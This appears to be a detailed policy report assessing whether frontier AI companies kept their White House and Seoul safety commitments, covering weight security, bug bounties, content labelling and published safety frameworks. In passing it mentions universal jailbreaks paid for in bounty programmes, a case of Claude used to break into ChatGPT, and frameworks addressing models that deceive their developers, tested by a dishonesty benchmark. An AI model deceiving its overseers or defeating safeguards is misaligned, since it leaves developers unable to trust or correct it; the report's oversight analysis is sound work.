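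Companies have also become more open about their outside testers, the subject of paragraph VIII. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) listed a company that described the kinds of organisations that tested its models without naming them. By summer 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all named at least some of their testers. The contents page of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card lists two, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

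For the other signatories in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, the evidence is older and concerns what their reports contain. None of the index's 37 indicators measures how long after a model's release its report appeared. Meta's report on Muse Spark, which included results on dangerous capabilities, was a large improvement on the Llama 4 card. xAI published a report on Grok 4.1, but the institute found "gaping holes" in its tests, including a lack of data on whether the model could do AI research. The institute found no published safety tests for Mistral or Zhipu. Unless their flagship models are not advanced enough to count as frontier models, these two companies have not kept their Seoul promise to be open about how they assess risk.

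## Securing model weights, rewarding flaw reports and labelling AI content

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a safety report, but they see very little of how it guards its model weights. In 2024, weight security had the lowest average score of the eight White House commitments, and flaw reporting had the second lowest. Content labelling had the highest. The Seoul text repeats all three promises in shorter form, so xAI, Mistral and Zhipu made them too.

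### Which weights the promise covers

The third White House commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights. Customers can use a closed model such as GPT-5.5 over the internet without receiving its weights, so the weights count as unreleased even though the model is on sale. A thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards.

Publishing a model's weights on purpose does not break the promise to guard them. Mistral and Zhipu let anyone download the weights of their flagship models, according to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. Their duty to guard those weights ends once they publish them. Meta also published the weights of Llama 4 but has kept Muse Spark closed, while Google, OpenAI and xAI have published weights only for weaker models.

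Until then, all three parts of the promise apply: limited access, an insider-threat programme and secure storage. Under the White House text, the insider programme should be consistent with how the company protects its most valuable trade secrets. The standard therefore depends on each company's own practices, and a company that is careless with all its secrets could be just as careless with its weights.

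### What is known about weight security

Anthropic has published the most about weight security. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security standard the company put into effect with Claude Opus 4, partly to prevent theft of the weights. Its February 2026 risk report also has a section on weight security and its main controls. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic was the only signatory that had disclosed an insider-risk programme by the end of 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft had described secure research environments and access controls.

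OpenAI and Google have also written security standards. In its standard, OpenAI promises to publish summaries of independent audit results, a commitment that Zach Stein-Perlman's blog AI Lab Watch calls "fuzzy". Google's framework "recommends" a security level for each dangerous capability, which is weaker than promising to reach it.

The closest thing to an outside check is a set of security reviews that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. The reviews used a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. At level 3, a company can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic replied that RAND had done the assessments without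 access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders and governments using previously unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers.

The companies promised to invest in security, not to reach a particular level on RAND's scale, so a low level is not a breach. They do seem to be investing. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly been hiring from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Still, the reviews are relevant to the promise, because the commitment singles out insiders and Level 3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminals (attacksurfaceai, *Closing the AI Security Gap*).

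Public reports of break-ins are also limited evidence of how well companies protect model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But a company might not notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and it might not disclose a theft it did notice. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model restricted to selected organisations. Being able to use a model is different from having its weights, so this was not the kind of theft the commitment addresses.

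The verdict on weight security is "not shown" for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu. Anthropic comes closest to showing substantive compliance, but the evidence that it did what it promised comes from Anthropic itself.

### Secrecy or a confidential audit

Companies have a good reason to keep some details of their security secret, since a full account of their defences would help a thief. Even a published rating could show attackers which company is weakest, although a government able to steal model weights from a frontier developer could probably find that out without the rating.

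This argument against publishing the details has much less force against showing them to an auditor in confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover information security and rely on secure access to non-public material. The auditor could then publish a conclusion without the details. From the reported RAND levels, for example, readers learn roughly which attackers a company could stop but nothing about how to get in.

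Outside reviewers already examine confidential material on other safety questions. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material on the risk that its models could automate research and development. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. So a reviewer who depends on a company for access can still publish an unwelcome finding. METR's review did not cover weight security.

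Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested one by September, when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The Seoul promise to share unpublished details with home governments and other trusted actors supports the same conclusion. A government could help in return, because it has classified intelligence about attackers that the companies lack.

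The law may eventually require steps that the pledges left optional. Under an Illinois law, SB 315, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they have met the law's requirements for their safety frameworks. The auditor will see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. These audits should also cover weight security, since the frameworks that METR studied include commitments to secure weights.

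### Bug bounties

A company can keep the fourth White House commitment either by rewarding reports of weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors" or by adding AI systems to its existing bug bounty programme. A company that chooses the second option can pay only for software flaws, such as a hole in its login system, and nothing for a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a pathogen.

The Future of Life Institute's index compares the programmes as of 3 June 2026. The verdicts in the last column are based on its evidence.

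| Company | Pays for unsafe model behaviour? | Top reward | Who can take part | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, on biology | $35,000 | Members of a private programme | Substantive |
| OpenAI | Yes, on biology | $25,000 | People invited or accepted | Substantive |
| Google | In part, including "rogue actions" | $20,000 | Almost anyone | Substantive |
| Meta | No, only privacy and security flaws | $30,000 | Anyone | Substantive, but narrow |
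| xAI | No | $20,000 | Not stated | Nominal |
| Mistral, Zhipu | No public programme found | – | – | Non-compliance |

Anthropic and OpenAI pay their top rewards for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a range of questions. OpenAI's prize was for the first person to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biology questions. Universal jailbreaks are the kind of weakness the commitment was meant to cover, but both schemes are narrow, and OpenAI's ran for only two months, until 22 June.

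Meta's programme accepts attacks on the model itself, such as extracting its training data, so it meets the second option. However, the index is inconsistent about the programme's scope. According to its summary, Meta's bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but its detailed entry lists only privacy and security.

xAI explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety issues. AGORA's copy of the Seoul text lists flaw reporting among best practices "related to frontier AI safety", so a programme that rejects safety reports answers to the promise in form only. Mistral and Zhipu might have private programmes, but unpublicised ones would attract few reports. The remaining defence for these two companies is that their models fall short of the frontier.

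Bounties can reveal serious problems. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that someone used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026 as part of a bug-hunting programme.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that unclear company policies discouraged outside research, partly because researchers feared legal action. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test a system in good faith. Neither set of commitments requires one. The index mentions a safe harbour only at Meta, where it covers only researchers who comply fully with the company's rules. The index doesn't show whether the other companies offer one.

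Anthropic and OpenAI make participants sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding, so the public may never learn what participants found. Google lets researchers decide when to publish, though it expects advance notice and may withhold the reward if a disclosure puts users in immediate danger.

### Two kinds of label

Companies can label an AI-generated image in two main ways. The first is to attach provenance data to the file, a signed record of the image's origin and edits. The main standard for this is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it. In 2024, six of the eight White House signatories whose flagship models made images or audio sat on the coalition's steering committee. The second way is to put a watermark in the image itself. Google's SynthID, for instance, changes an image's pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but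 software can detect.

Provenance data can hold more information about an image's history than a watermark can, but it is easy to lose. OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that uploading a file, resizing it or taking a screenshot can remove the data. A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

The White House text allows either watermarking or provenance data, as long as the method is "robust". It also requires tools for checking whether a company's system generated a piece of content, which the Seoul text does not mention. The White House text exempts content that nobody would mistake for reality and the default voices of AI assistants.

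| Company | Provenance data | Watermark | Checking tool | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since 2024 | SynthID, since 2026 | Public | Substantive |
| Google | Not listed in the index | SynthID | Limited access | Substantive |
| Meta | Yes | Yes, plus visible labels | None listed | Substantive on labels, tool not shown |
| Zhipu | Chinese law requires it | Optional under the law | Not required | Not shown |
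| xAI, Mistral | None found | None found | Not required | Not shown |

The labelling commitment did not apply to Anthropic in 2024, when its flagship model did not generate images or audio. In 2026, the index found no labels from the company.

OpenAI changed the most. It had attached C2PA data to its images since 2024, but a screenshot removes that data, so it is not very robust. OpenAI added SynthID to images on 19 May 2026 and to audio on 31 July. The index's cutoff was two weeks after the May announcement, but it still listed OpenAI as having no image watermark. OpenAI also opened a public checking page, nearly three years after making the promise, and the page now accepts images, audio files and PDFs.

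Google's detector was open only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, according to a 2025 announcement cited by the index. Access may have widened since. Google promised to develop a tool and has done so, but members of the public who cannot use it get little benefit from it.

The index credits Zhipu with labelling because a Chinese standard requires it, but the requirement does not show that Zhipu labels its content. OpenAI started watermarking text in the European Union in October 2026 in response to a law. Neither set of commitments covers text, and OpenAI had held back an earlier text watermark partly because it feared stigmatising non-native English speakers.

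OpenAI describes its watermarks as durable, but its announcement gives no figures for how many remain detectable after editing or uploading. The institute defines its watermarking indicator to include robustness of detection, but its entries contain no test results. When OpenAI's checker finds no signal, the result is inconclusive because the label may have been lost. The checker also looks only for OpenAI's own content, so users cannot tell from a blank result whether a picture is real.

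## Who published a safety framework by the February 2025 deadline

Unlike the promises on weight security, bounties and labels, the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework had a deadline, the Paris summit that opened on 10 February 2025. By then ten of the twenty signatories had published a finished framework and xAI had published a draft. Nvidia published its framework at around the same time. IBM and Samsung published documents that do not deal with severe risks from frontier models, and the other six companies published nothing.

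The main record of these frameworks is METR's index. In December 2025, METR listed twelve published frameworks and six signatories without one, and described the IBM and Samsung documents separately. The counts were the same in the version online on 14 March 2025. No signatory that had missed the deadline published a framework in the nine months between.

### The twenty signatories

The table is in rough order of publication, and the last column gives the date of the latest evidence.

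| Company | Signed | First framework | By 10 February 2025? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 | Yes | Version 3.4 (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 | Yes | Published (June 2026) |
| Google | May 2024 | May 2024 | Yes | Published (June 2026) |
| Magic | February 2025 | July 2024 | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| Naver | May 2024 | Between July 2024 and early February 2025 | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
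| Meta | May 2024 | Early February 2025 | Yes | Published (June 2026) |
| G42 | May 2024 | About 6 February 2025 | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| Cohere | May 2024 | February 2025 | Probably | Published (December 2025) |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Early February 2025 | Probably | Published (December 2025) |
| Amazon | May 2024 | About 9 February 2025 | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft 10 February 2025, final version 20 August 2025 | Draft only | New framework (June 2026) |
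| Nvidia | February 2025 | By 14 March 2025 | Unclear | Published (December 2025) |
| IBM | May 2024 | Summary of existing practices only | No | No severe-risk framework (December 2025) |
| Samsung | May 2024 | Framework for on-device AI only | No | No severe-risk framework (December 2025) |
| Mistral | May 2024 | None | No | None (June 2026) |
| Zhipu | May 2024 | None | No | None (June 2026) |
| Inflection | May 2024 | None | No | None (December 2025) |
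| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None | No | None (December 2025) |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None | No | None (December 2025) |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None | No | None (December 2025) |

Some of these dates are better supported than others. A later version of METR's index dates Anthropic's first policy to September 2023, and Alaga and colleagues give the months for OpenAI, Google and Magic. METR linked to several other frameworks in March 2025, and their file names contain dates. Cohere's includes "february-2025", and Amazon's includes what look like the dates of a draft on 7 February and a final version on 9 February. The address of G42's file contains what appears to be an upload time corresponding to 6 February.

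The dates for Naver, Meta and Microsoft depend partly on their places in METR's list, which seems to be in order of publication because every framework with a known date falls in sequence. Naver comes between Magic and Meta, and Microsoft comes between Cohere and Amazon. If the order is wrong somewhere, Cohere or Microsoft could have published a few days late, which would change the count of companies that met the deadline.

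The deadline is also slightly unclear. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a paper from the month before the summit, gives it as the summit's two days, 10 and 11 February, and is one of the few sources to state both dates. Using the second day would not change the result for any company with a known publication date.

Six of the twelve frameworks, counting xAI's draft, came out in roughly the first ten days of February. Of the companies that signed in Seoul, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published one. Magic signed later and had also published its framework before signing.

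Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework by mid-March 2025, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere (Cohere, G42 and Naver). All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published, probably all on time. They also had the six highest scores on the White House commitments at the end of 2024. Of the ten companies that signed only the Seoul commitments, four published.

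### xAI's draft and final version

xAI put out a document on the day of the deadline, so a reader who checks only for a file with the right title and date would pass it. But xAI (2025) called it a "first draft iteration" that it expected to apply to "future models not currently in development". The draft therefore covered none of the models that xAI had already built or was building. The company planned to release an updated version within three months.

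A second file from xAI (2025), dated 20 February, opens with the same words and is still marked as a draft. The three months ran out on 10 May without an update. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed this out, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported it. (The article says xAI released the draft at the Seoul summit in February. The February summit was the one in Paris.)

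xAI's finished framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August 2025, 191 days after the Seoul deadline and 102 days after the company's own deadline. xAI released Grok 4 in July, after both deadlines but before the finished framework. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the February draft as largely placeholders and the August version as more complete.

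In March 2025, METR found that xAI's draft included thresholds but no conditions under which the company would halt deployment or development. Companies committed to set such conditions in their frameworks under paragraph IV of the Seoul text, so xAI had complied only nominally by the deadline. By December, METR had found conditions for halting deployment in the August version, which is assessed separately, based on its contents.

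xAI replaced that framework too. The current one, from xAI (2026), is a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" dated 30 June 2026, and it borrows terms from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Nvidia's three days

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI agreed to the commitments three days before the deadline. Magic had published its policy the previous summer. Holding the other three to the deadline seems harsh, because a serious framework takes more than three days to write, but they could have waited to sign until they were ready.

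Nvidia's "Frontier AI Risk Assessment" was in METR's index by 14 March, five weeks after Nvidia signed. The index lists it last, after xAI's draft of 10 February, which suggests that Nvidia published on or after deadline day. It was at most about a month late. Short notice does not explain why MiniMax and 01.AI still had no framework ten months after signing.

It is also unclear whether Nvidia's and Cohere's documents are the kind of framework the commitment called for. METR counts both, but notes that they emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophic ones, and it found no capability thresholds in either. The total of twelve therefore counts published documents, some of which may turn out to be frameworks in name only.

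### IBM and Samsung

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other product rather than in a data centre. METR does not count either document as a framework for severe risks in its index, but in a footnote to its December 2025 report it calls them "similar documents" that the companies published in response to Seoul.

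Both companies evidently knew that something was due, but they had promised a framework on severe risks from frontier models. A summary of general governance lacks that content, however good the governance is, so publishing one is only nominal compliance.

Samsung has the better excuse of the two. A model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to be among the most capable of its time, and a framework for such models may cover most of the AI that Samsung ships. But Samsung could have said so in a document that also explained what it would do if it built a larger model.

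### Why the published counts differ

At most four of the sixteen signatories had published frameworks by December 2024, not the twelve reported in some secondary accounts. In September 2024, Alaga and colleagues counted only four frameworks in existence, and one of those was from Magic, which had not yet signed. The only other framework that could have come out before the end of the year is Naver's.

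The mistake probably comes from combining two correct numbers. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, a total METR first reported in 2025. Ten of the original sixteen had done so, counting xAI's draft.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counts twelve companies that published frameworks. It says they did so "following the AI Seoul Summit", but three of them already had policies before the summit, as METR noted in August 2024.

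*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish a framework by the deadline. These included all three Chinese signatories, but the paper adds that the problem was not specific to China. The eight must be METR's six plus IBM and Samsung, so the two counts differ in how they treat those two companies. Neither count includes xAI, which was late with its final version.

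Twelve of the twenty companies have published a safety framework, which is the right figure for most purposes. Ten had published finished frameworks by the deadline, or nine if only the original sixteen companies are counted.

### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project graded the sixteen original signatories in February 2025 in a report card called the Seoul Commitment Tracker. Its staff checked whether each company had fulfilled every component of the promise. They also gave each company a letter grade for the quality of its policy and, where there was evidence, how well it had carried the policy out.

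According to the press release from The Midas Project (2025), ten of the sixteen companies had failed to fulfil some component of their commitments, and six got an F. The top grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project called risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but found that many of the policies addressed serious dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and models that deceive their developers.

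ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives a fuller breakdown of the tracker: six companies had met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. "Ten failed" combines the last two groups. It is easy to misread because ten is also the number of original signatories that had published something.

These numbers fit METR's well. Six of the original signatories, counting IBM and Samsung, had no framework for severe risks, and six fell short in the tracker. The other ten had published frameworks. In the tracker, six of those met every component and four met only some. The press release names Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten failures. Meta and xAI had published by then, so they are presumably among the four that met only some components, while Mistral had published nothing.

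The grades and the count of failures measure different things. The tracker judged that six companies had done everything the promise required, yet none of them got better than a B-, so a reader who sees only the grades could conclude that nobody kept the promise. The headline count of ten failures includes both Meta and Mistral, though Meta had at least published a document that people could criticise.

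The tracker is also one watchdog's opinion, formed within days of a rush of new documents. Its finding about which companies had published nothing is easy to check and matches METR's. Deciding which frameworks were complete takes more judgment, because the Seoul text sets no standard for precision and readers may disagree about whether a threshold is specific enough.

### What had changed by 2026

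The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index has an indicator for the Seoul commitments and covers seven of the signatories. Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) had published a framework by June 2026. Zhipu and Mistral had not, almost sixteen months after the deadline, and the institute's first recommendation to each is to publish one.

The indicator also records how far companies have put their frameworks into practice. It lists Anthropic's and Meta's as "substantially implemented", which means most of the policies, processes and technical safeguards are fully working. OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's are listed as "in progress".

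Anyone can confirm that a company published a framework, but these labels are weaker evidence of implementation than they appear. Anthropic's entry attributes its status to the company's own survey answer. Meta's entry uses the same description without naming a source, though Meta also answered the survey. xAI did not, and the index does not explain how it determined xAI's status.

The labels also do not allow a fair comparison between companies. A short framework with few requirements is easier to implement in full than a long, demanding one, and a company that admits it has work left looks worse than one that judges its own progress more generously. This indicator therefore does not show that Meta takes its framework more seriously than Google does.

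The institute's grades for safety frameworks can also mislead. Zhipu got a D- in that category without having a framework, while xAI, which had written two drafts and a final version, got a D. The institute explains that Zhipu's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". So the grade gives Zhipu some credit for rules it has to follow, and is little evidence of whether it kept a voluntary promise.

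By November 2026, METR's index listed version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. Most companies that published early have kept revising their frameworks, while most that missed the deadline still haven't published one.

### Why eight companies did not publish

METR's index gives no reasons for the gaps, and most of the companies have not given any either. Some of the available explanations justify the gaps better than others.

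Some of the companies no longer build frontier models. Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. 01.AI reportedly stopped trying to train the largest models around the start of 2025. A company in this position has little to assess, so a policy on catastrophic risk would understandably not be a top priority.

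The timing weakens this explanation. Inflection signed in Seoul two months after losing its staff, and 01.AI signed at about the time it was scaling back, so each knew roughly what it would be building when it promised a framework.

A company without a frontier model can also write a framework with little effort. Magic, a start-up that makes coding models, published a policy with illustrative danger levels and promised to develop detailed tests before it deployed a frontier coding model. METR has drafted an example framework for developers that have not reached the frontier. A similar policy of a page or two, with a clear condition for doing more, would have done much to keep the promise. Cohere, which sells mostly to businesses, published a framework built around the risks to its own customers.

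Zhipu's case is different, because it still competes with the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute describes its approach as deferring entirely to government guidance, which the institute's reviewers call "complete passivity". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* describes domestic commitments that seventeen Chinese developers made in 2024, including a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Following Chinese rules may well make a company safer, but neither that nor a second pledge fulfils the Seoul promise to publish a framework. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a lack of concern among its leadership does not seem to explain the missing framework.

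The institute finds that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks from frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. This might explain why the company was in no hurry to write the safety policy it had committed to.

Mistral could conceivably have an unpublished framework. It has signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of the riskiest models give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. According to the extracts in METR's December 2025 report, these developers have to publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk. A confidential framework would still be useful, but it would not meet the commitment to publish one.

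None of the trackers gives a specific reason why MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute did not publish a framework. The institute's absence is awkward for the governments that announced the commitments. In its May 2024 press release, the UK government emphasised that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had agreed not to deploy models whose risks they could not control, but the only Chinese company on the original list and one of the two Emirati organisations published nothing about how they would make that decision.

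The summit where the frameworks fell due put little pressure on companies to publish them. A company that arrived without one could expect more criticism from a small watchdog than from the hosts. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus towards investment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes discussion of risk as having been "excised" from the main event. It reports that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on company safety frameworks off site, in hotels around Paris.

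## What the published frameworks commit companies to

The Seoul signatories agreed to set and explain thresholds, plan safeguards, decide in advance what to do with a model that reaches a threshold, assign responsibilities, and explain how outsiders take part. By December 2025, six of the twelve published frameworks had all the main parts. Three had no thresholds based on what a model can do, and most of the other nine used wording that an outsider would struggle to test.

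### What the twelve frameworks contain

In the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements* report, METR checked each framework for nine elements. Seven of them correspond fairly closely to the Seoul text:

| Element | Seoul paragraph | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | II | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Timing of tests | I and II | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
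| Safeguards for released models | III | 12 | – |
| Security for model weights | III | 11 | Naver |
| Conditions for halting deployment | IV | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | IV | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Accountability | VI and VIII | 12 | – |

The other two elements are a plan for updating the framework, which all twelve have, and a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, which seven have. Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all nine.

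METR's table records whether a framework includes an element, not how strong that element is. It gives Nvidia and G42 the same kind of tick for halting development, although G42's commitment is much firmer. Nvidia's framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but the passage METR quotes gives no condition for using them. G42 must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it can't reach the level of security the model needs. METR warns on its index page that listing a document is not an endorsement of its substance.

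The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. Cohere's instead covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Most of these harms fall outside the severe risks from frontier models that the Seoul text addresses. Cohere said it left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because it considers research on those risks immature.

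A framework can keep the promise without capability thresholds, because the Seoul text also allows other kinds, such as thresholds based on estimates of risk. Nvidia scores risks by likelihood, severity and observability, and Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high. A company could build a threshold on either scheme by naming the rating at which it would hold a model back. But Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere, Naver and Nvidia the three lowest marks (5%, 7% and 11%) in the part of their study that covers thresholds and acceptable risk. Two separate readings thus found little in these frameworks that would work as a threshold.

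### Testing "meaningful uplift"

Many thresholds for biological weapons depend on "uplift", which is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), most published thresholds are slight variations on the question of whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat.

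AGORA's copy of the Seoul text ends with the line "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Microsoft's framework is a good test of whether this is possible. It rates a model's risk as "high" if the model gives "a meaningful uplift" to someone with, for example, a science education who is trying to develop and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

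Suppose Microsoft recruits 200 science graduates for a trial and gives them a harmless task that resembles one step of the process. Ten of the 100 who can use only the internet succeed, compared with 16 of the 100 who can also use the model. Has the model crossed the threshold?

The success rate rose from 10% to 16%, a relative increase of 60%, but 84 of the people with the model still failed. A gap this small could easily be chance, and the definition doesn't specify whether a doubtful result should count for or against the model, or how much uplift on one step matters if the later steps are harder. Two careful people could therefore disagree, from the same results, about whether Microsoft had to act.

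A fair minimum reading of the Seoul text is that competent people with the same test results should usually reach the same assessment. "Meaningful uplift" doesn't meet that standard unless Microsoft has written a more precise definition internally, and the public couldn't see that definition. Microsoft could reply that the Seoul text doesn't specify who should be able to make the assessment, and that its own experts can. But a company can always form an opinion of its own model, so that reading would require almost nothing.

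A threshold can be clearer than this without using numbers. Amazon's threshold refers to "material uplift", which is no clearer, but it also specifies that the uplift would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. This gives testers something definite to look for, although they could test for it only indirectly, using safe substitutes.

Companies also measure uplift against different baselines. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools. If a rival releases a model that gives dangerous help, Amazon's own model adds less to what is already available, so it could fall below the threshold without becoming any safer. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, which does not change when competitors release new models.

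Few companies use numbers at all. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less from Stelling and colleagues on quantitative thresholds. Two of the exceptions show what is possible:

- OpenAI's top threshold for self-improvement includes a case where a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.
- Magic's threshold for hacking includes a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws at least tenfold.

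Companies can reasonably defend vaguer wording, because nobody yet knows which test results predict a catastrophe. Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article about discussions at the Paris summit, lists which evaluation methods to use for each type of threshold as an open question. A precise threshold can also be based on the wrong measure. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls it an imperfect proxy for risk. Still, a company that doesn't know where to set a threshold can choose a provisional number and publish its reasons if it later changes it.

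### xAI's numbers

xAI's framework of August 2025 has more numbers than most. It is concerned with events that could cause more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. For OpenAI, severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, so xAI's bar is far lower and, on paper, much more cautious.

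But a death toll is not something that a tester can read off a model. To use this threshold, xAI would need to explain which test results imply a serious risk of a hundred deaths. It has two numerical rules for deployment, and neither does this:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set xAI developed with SecureBio.
- The model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

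Anyone with the results could tell whether a model had passed, so these rules meet the Seoul provision on checking better than "meaningful uplift" does. But the first rule measures how often a model refuses, not what it could do for someone who got around the refusals, and a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass the second. The Seoul text leaves each company to decide whether its thresholds are high enough.

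xAI's August framework sets no numerical threshold for hacking. The company relied on its models' ordinary refusals because outside tests had found the models less capable than a human professional. Its February draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version, according to Stelling and colleagues. By the time the final version came out, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

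xAI did not strictly break its own rule, since the draft applied only to models that were not yet in development. But it dropped a threshold shortly after releasing a model that would have crossed it, and outsiders lost the clearest test they had. METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds. It quotes the framework's general description of its "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures", so its count is the more generous of the two readings.

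The framework is weaker still on what happens after a breach. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judges the risks "material and unjustifiable". This leaves xAI free to do nothing, so the framework complied only nominally with paragraph IV, which calls for an explicit process. (xAI replaced it in June 2026.)

### How SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks is the study by Stelling and colleagues, who did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which made 780 scores. The criteria fall into four parts with equal weight:

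- Risk identification: how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis: how much risk it accepts, and which test results would trigger which safeguards.
- Risk treatment: the safeguards themselves, and how it checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can object and who audits.

Each score is 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework that does not mention a criterion gets 0%, and one that addresses it moderately, with important gaps, gets 50%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything. The team published the reasons for every score, with quotations, in over 100,000 words.

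| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
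| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best provisions combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

These scores are very low, but they measure companies against a demanding standard. The researchers call the criteria aspirational, and drew them from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, which have had decades to develop it. One criterion, for example, requires a company to state its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company does this, and the Seoul text does not require it.

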